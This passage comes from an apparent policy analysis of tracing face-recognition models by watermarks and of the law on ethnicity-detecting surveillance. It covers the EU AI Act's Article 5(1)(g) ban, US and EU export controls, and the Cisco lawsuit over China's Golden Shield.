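The only visible output may be an alarm from a small classifier that someone built on the maker's embeddings. For this situation, *ArmSSL* (2026) puts a mark in the underlying network that a tester can detect through the classifier's answers. The mark remained statistically significant after every layer was fine-tuned, and changed little when less than 40% of the weights were removed. However, the significance threshold was a probability of 0.05, which would wrongly flag one unmarked model in 20. That is too loose to support an accusation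 by itself, and the tester still has to be able to query the classifier.

Outsiders do sometimes obtain the software, as they did with Dahua's development kit and the IJOP phone app. A watermark can be firmer evidence of origin than a few lines of code, such as the Megvii login code in that app, but it would not show that the maker had supplied the model or knew about its use. If the model is public, every download carries the same mark, so the mark cannot show who downloaded it.

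Tracing a model's origin also helps only if someone with power over the user cares about the result. A police ministry that learns its detector descends from a foreign company's model has no reason to switch it off.

### Where proof of origin helps

Procurement is probably the best opportunity to test the software. A city or an airport buying cameras can insist on a test before it signs, and a vendor that wants the contract has a reason to agree. The tester then has access to the system, and the buyer can refuse the contract if the software contains a model whose licence forbids the planned use.

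Tracing can also help when a customer passes on software it was not supposed to share. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) describes a way to give each customer's copy its own hidden signature. In tests on 100 copies, over 99% of the signature's bits survived fine-tuning. If a copy sold to a hospital turned up in a police system, the maker would know which customer to question and could stop supplying that customer. This works only while the maker controls who gets a copy. When Meta's Llama leaked, a mark shared by every copy could not have shown who leaked it.

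In a sanctions case, an investigator could use a mark to show that a product sold under a new name contains a blacklisted company's model. A model's maker could also use a mark as evidence that a supplier broke its licence, if the supplier is in a country where courts enforce licences. For example, evidence that a camera company was selling one of InsightFace's research-only models might be enough to bring a claim.

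A clause against ethnic profiling would be harder to enforce, because a door-entry system and a Uyghur detector built from the same model would carry the same mark. The maker would also need evidence of what the product does, such as the manuals and tenders that IPVM collected.

Makers of open models may not be preparing to trace copies. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of widely used open models, including Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of watermarks or other tracing methods. Some makers may have marked their models without saying so. If existing copies carry no mark, makers can still try to identify them with fingerprints.

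## Law, export controls and court claims

Proof that a police detector contains a maker's model is useful only if a law holds someone responsible. The European Union bans certain systems that sort people by race or religion, and the United States restricts what companies can sell to firms and police forces that it has linked to repression. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China outlawed in 1999, sued an American supplier for damages, but the US Supreme Court ended their case in June 2026.

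### The EU's ban on biometric categorisation

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that "categorise individually natural persons based on their biometric data" in order to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data includes faces, voices, DNA and the way somebody walks. The ban covers both supplying and using such a system in the EU, so a vendor or a police force can break it.

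The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give examples of practices the Act prohibits and practices it allows. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the prohibitions mean.

| System | How the Commission treats it |
| --- | --- |
| Claims to tell a person's race from their voice | Banned |
| Claims to tell a person's religion from their face or tattoos | Banned |
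| Sorts people by skin or eye colour | Allowed |
| Sorts people by clothing or accessories, such as a scarf or a cross | Outside the definition of biometric categorisation |
| Analyses the DNA of crime victims to find their origin | Allowed |
| Labels a lawfully acquired set of photographs to check it for bias | Allowed |

A Uyghur alarm like the one Huawei and Megvii tested would almost certainly be illegal in the EU. However, the EU's ban does not cover a camera that reports only headscarves, although the police officer who reads the report can infer from it what a detector would have flagged.

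The list of forbidden inferences includes race but not ethnic origin or nationality. A court would probably treat "Uyghur" as a racial category, since the Commission uses ethnicity in its examples. Maharashtra's dialect tool would be harder to classify if an EU country copied it, because officials could say that it infers nationality. A system that escapes the ban because it infers some other sensitive trait counts as high-risk under the Act and must meet rules on data quality and human oversight. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

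Published readings of the EU AI Act differ on whether its ban covers counting people by group, as St Petersburg's cameras reportedly do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* places such estimates outside the ban, as a form of group analysis. The Commission lists them as examples of individual categorisation, which makes more sense because the software has to classify each face before it can count anyone.

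### Exceptions for police, security services and open models

Article 5(1)(g) ends with an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, "or categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read alone, those last words could let police sort faces by race whenever they were investigating a crime. The Commission reads them narrowly. Its example is an investigator who filters seized images of child abuse by age, hair colour or scars to identify victims. The Commission also explains that the EU needed a separate treaty basis for the parts of the Act that restrict police use of biometric categorisation, which would be odd if police were exempt anyway. The narrow reading is therefore the better one, but no court has confirmed it. (Denmark and Ireland have treaty opt-outs that may free their police from this part of the Act.)

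The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on purpose, so it also applies to a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. The Court of Justice includes the prevention of terrorism in national security, and the authorities in Xinjiang cite terrorism as the reason for their surveillance. A European government could try the same argument, but it would fail if the police also used the system for ordinary crime, because the Act covers systems with both uses.

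The EU AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from its bans. Someone who publishes a free ethnicity detector as part of a business can break the law, like a company that sells one. A hobbyist may not be covered, because the Act's definition of supply requires a commercial activity. Publishing an ordinary face matcher is legal because it is not a categorisation system, but a person who adds an ethnicity detector to it and uses it at work breaks the ban. Unlike the terms of a private licence, the ban applies to people who have not agreed to it.

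The Commission expects makers of general vision-language models to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, but accepts that for this ban they may be able to do little more than forbid the use in their terms.

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, leaving Article 5(1)(g) unchanged and adding two stricter bans, on systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A maker can be liable under the new bans even if it never intended such output, provided that the output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. If Article 5(1)(g) used that test, the maker of a model that names a person's race on request would have to prevent such answers. The test would still not cover a face matcher, because somebody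 would first have to train and add a classifier.

The same amendment makes it easier to audit systems for bias. Any provider or deployer may now process ethnic data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, a limit the EU's data protection bodies asked for in January, according to the National Law Review. They must show that other data would not work, keep the ethnic data from third parties, and delete it when finished.

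The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A separate directive for police work allows such processing only where strictly necessary and prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on those grounds.

### Where the ban stops

National authorities have been able to enforce the AI Act's bans since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. No authority appears to have announced a fine or an order under Article 5(1)(g). The ban may have discouraged vendors from offering race labels in Europe, but there is no good evidence either way.

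The Act governs what happens on the EU market, so a foreign company that sells there must comply. But it seems not to cover a European company that builds an ethnicity detector and sells it only to police abroad, which leaves export rules as the only law that could stop the sale. The company neither supplies nor uses the system in the EU, and the Act excludes development work before a product reaches the market.

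The Act does not apply to a government outside the EU that persecutes its own residents. It would apply to a member state's police, but the state's own authority would be responsible for enforcing it. The Commission could take the state to the Court of Justice, but such cases usually take years.

The ban also does not cover matching a face to a name, which can be enough to single out a group. In March 2025 Hungary passed a law aimed at Pride marches that lets police use face recognition to identify people who attend banned events. The software would only supply a marcher's name, and anything the police inferred about that person's sexual orientation would come from their presence at the march. The next item after the ban, Article 5(1)(h), restricts live face recognition by police but does not ban searches of recorded footage.

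### The US Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that nobody may supply with American goods, software or technology without a licence. In October 2019 the department added 28 Chinese organisations for their part in the repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang and eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu and the voice recognition company iFlytek. The department said it would normally refuse licences, except for items such as protective equipment.

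The restriction applies to an item wherever it is in the world. A distributor in Singapore may not resell an American chip to Hikvision without a licence, and some foreign products made with American parts or technology also need one. But the list controls only what goes to these companies. It does not stop them from selling to police in China or require them to remove a function from their products.

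Older American rules restricted exports by type of product, which left a large gap. According to *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, the rules on crime control equipment covered police batons, whips, helmets and shields, but not networking software or hardware. Congress suspended exports of such equipment to China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but an American company could still build a police database there without a licence. The Entity List avoids this problem because it applies to named buyers.

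The listing ended Nvidia's and Intel's work with China's largest surveillance companies, the Associated Press found. In December 2021 the US Treasury also barred Americans from buying SenseTime's shares, saying that a SenseTime subsidiary had developed software to determine ethnicity, with a focus on Uyghurs. SenseTime called the accusation unfounded, briefly postponed its share sale, and then raised about $740 million in Hong Kong.

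The companies nevertheless kept growing. Hikvision's revenue rose from about 50 billion yuan in 2018 to about 92 billion in 2024, though it might have risen faster without the listing. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that listed Chinese companies were getting restricted Nvidia chips through subsidiaries and intermediaries, or renting access to them. IPVM's 2023 evidence about Hikvision's Uyghur-detecting cameras, which used Nvidia chips, and the later data centre documents that C4ADS found suggest that American hardware kept arriving.

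Cutting off chips is a poor way to stop ethnicity detection because the software needs little computing power. A chip shortage would do more to limit how many camera feeds a police force can analyse at once. Cameras and software that police installed before October 2019 kept working, though some may have become harder to repair or update.

### Why published weights escape

American export rules do not apply to most software that is already public, meaning that anyone can get it without restrictions on passing it on. A laboratory in California needs a licence to email its face matcher to SenseTime, but not to post the weights on a public website where SenseTime can download them.

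When the US put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Google stopped supplying its own apps for new Huawei phones, but Huawei kept using the open-source version of Android on them.

Weights that a company gives only to people who sign an agreement are less clearly exempt from export controls, since the agreement may limit who can have them. Once such weights leak, as Llama's did, whether they are exempt makes little practical difference. In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to control the weights of the most advanced AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models with published weights, and in May 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the whole rule. The rule would not have covered face recognition models anyway, because training them takes a tiny fraction of that computing.

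A rule that covered the publication of code and model weights would restrict academics who share code and outsiders who test open models, while laboratories in other countries could still publish equivalent weights. The best public face recognition models are already so widespread that a ban now would mostly burden people who obey it.

### EU export rules on surveillance technology

In 2021 the EU rewrote its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Regulation 2021/821 added a category for cyber-surveillance items, meaning products specially designed to watch people covertly by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence for such a product, even if it is not on the EU's control list, when a national authority warns that it may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter whose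 own checks reveal such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

The rules might cover sales like one made in 2015. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that Morpho, a French company that later became Idemia, had won a contract to supply face recognition equipment to Shanghai's police. Idemia said it was an older system for identifying faces in recorded footage. Today the company would have to ask what the police wanted the equipment for, and the French authorities could refuse a licence.

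They would first have to decide that the equipment was specially designed for covert surveillance. In 2024 the Commission advised exporters that face recognition software for analysing stored video could qualify, but that each product needs a careful look. A vendor could argue that a street camera is not covert because it is in plain view, but people walking past can see the camera without knowing that software behind it is sorting them by ethnicity.

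Export controls are most useful before delivery. An exporter can stop sending updates and spare parts to a customer that turns out to be persecuting people, but neither the EU nor the US can recall a program that a foreign ministry runs on its own machines.

### The claims against Cisco

In 2011 Falun Gong practitioners sued the American networking company Cisco over the Golden Shield, China's national police surveillance network. They alleged that Chinese authorities had used it to find, detain and torture them.

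According to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the plaintiffs said that Cisco promoted its technology as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong, and that its engineers in California designed a system to recognise practitioners by patterns in their internet use. The plaintiffs' 2021 brief, *Doe v. Cisco Pls. Supplementary Brief re Nestle*, describes a specific Falun Gong module. The plaintiffs also said that Cisco later added video surveillance, which, combined with face recognition, became a main way of identifying people at protests and religious gatherings. Cisco has denied customising its products for repression. No court tested the evidence, because the judges had to assume at this stage of the case that the allegations were true.

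A trial court dismissed the case in 2014, but in 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed the claims against the company to continue. It held that a supplier is liable for helping with a violation of international law if it knew it was helping and its help had a substantial effect on the crime, even if it did not share the persecutors' purpose.

Three parts of its reasoning bear on recognition models.

- Lawful uses were no defence. The judges cited the men convicted after the Second World War of selling Zyklon B, a chemical for killing lice, to the SS, who used it to murder people.
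- Helping to find victims could be enough. In one of the court's examples, a Rwandan military chaplain had pointed out Tutsi refugees to soldiers, who took them away and killed them.
- Timing mattered. According to the complaint, China could not yet build such a system itself, which made Cisco's help more important.

On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling without deciding whether Cisco had done anything wrong. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. Six of the nine justices held that the statute lets courts hear such cases but not create new rights to sue, which they said is up to Congress. They added that these cases interfere with foreign policy. Eight justices agreed that a second law, on torture, does not cover people who merely help a torturer. Justice Sotomayor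 accused the majority of overruling a 2004 precedent without admitting it.

### What the ruling means for makers

Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a company that tailored a detector to a police force's campaign would have faced a serious risk of liability, while one that sold ordinary cameras without knowing of any abuse would not. The digital rights group EFF, supporting the plaintiffs, had argued that a ruling in their favour would not make companies liable merely for selling general-purpose products. The difficult cases would have involved sellers of such products who learned of a customer's abuses.

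After the Supreme Court's decision, even the maker of the tailored detector is safe from this kind of claim. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had backed the plaintiffs, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026) that the ruling effectively frees American companies to help repressive governments. That goes a little too far, since the Entity List still forbids unlicensed sales to the Xinjiang police. By Scheffer's count, only 52 of the 300 such lawsuits filed by 2022 succeeded. Some companies had paid large settlements, though, and the threat of them is gone unless Congress passes a new law.

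Courts elsewhere may be more open to such cases. In 2021 French judges placed Amesys, which had sold an internet surveillance system to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, under formal investigation for complicity in torture.

Holding suppliers liable is least effective when a state already has the tools it needs. If the plaintiffs had won against Cisco, they would have received money and other suppliers might have become more careful, but China's Golden Shield would have kept running. Chinese companies can now build such systems themselves, so it would also be harder to show that a foreign supplier's help had a substantial effect. The state itself is usually immune from lawsuits in other countries.

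The International Criminal Court can try officials and company executives for persecution, but not companies. Its statute requires that a person who assists in a crime do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and purpose may be harder to prove than knowledge. In 2020 the Court's prosecutor declined to open an investigation into the alleged crimes against Uyghurs inside China, because China is not a member. Myanmar is not a member either, but the Rohingya case could go ahead because the deportations ended in Bangladesh, which is a member.
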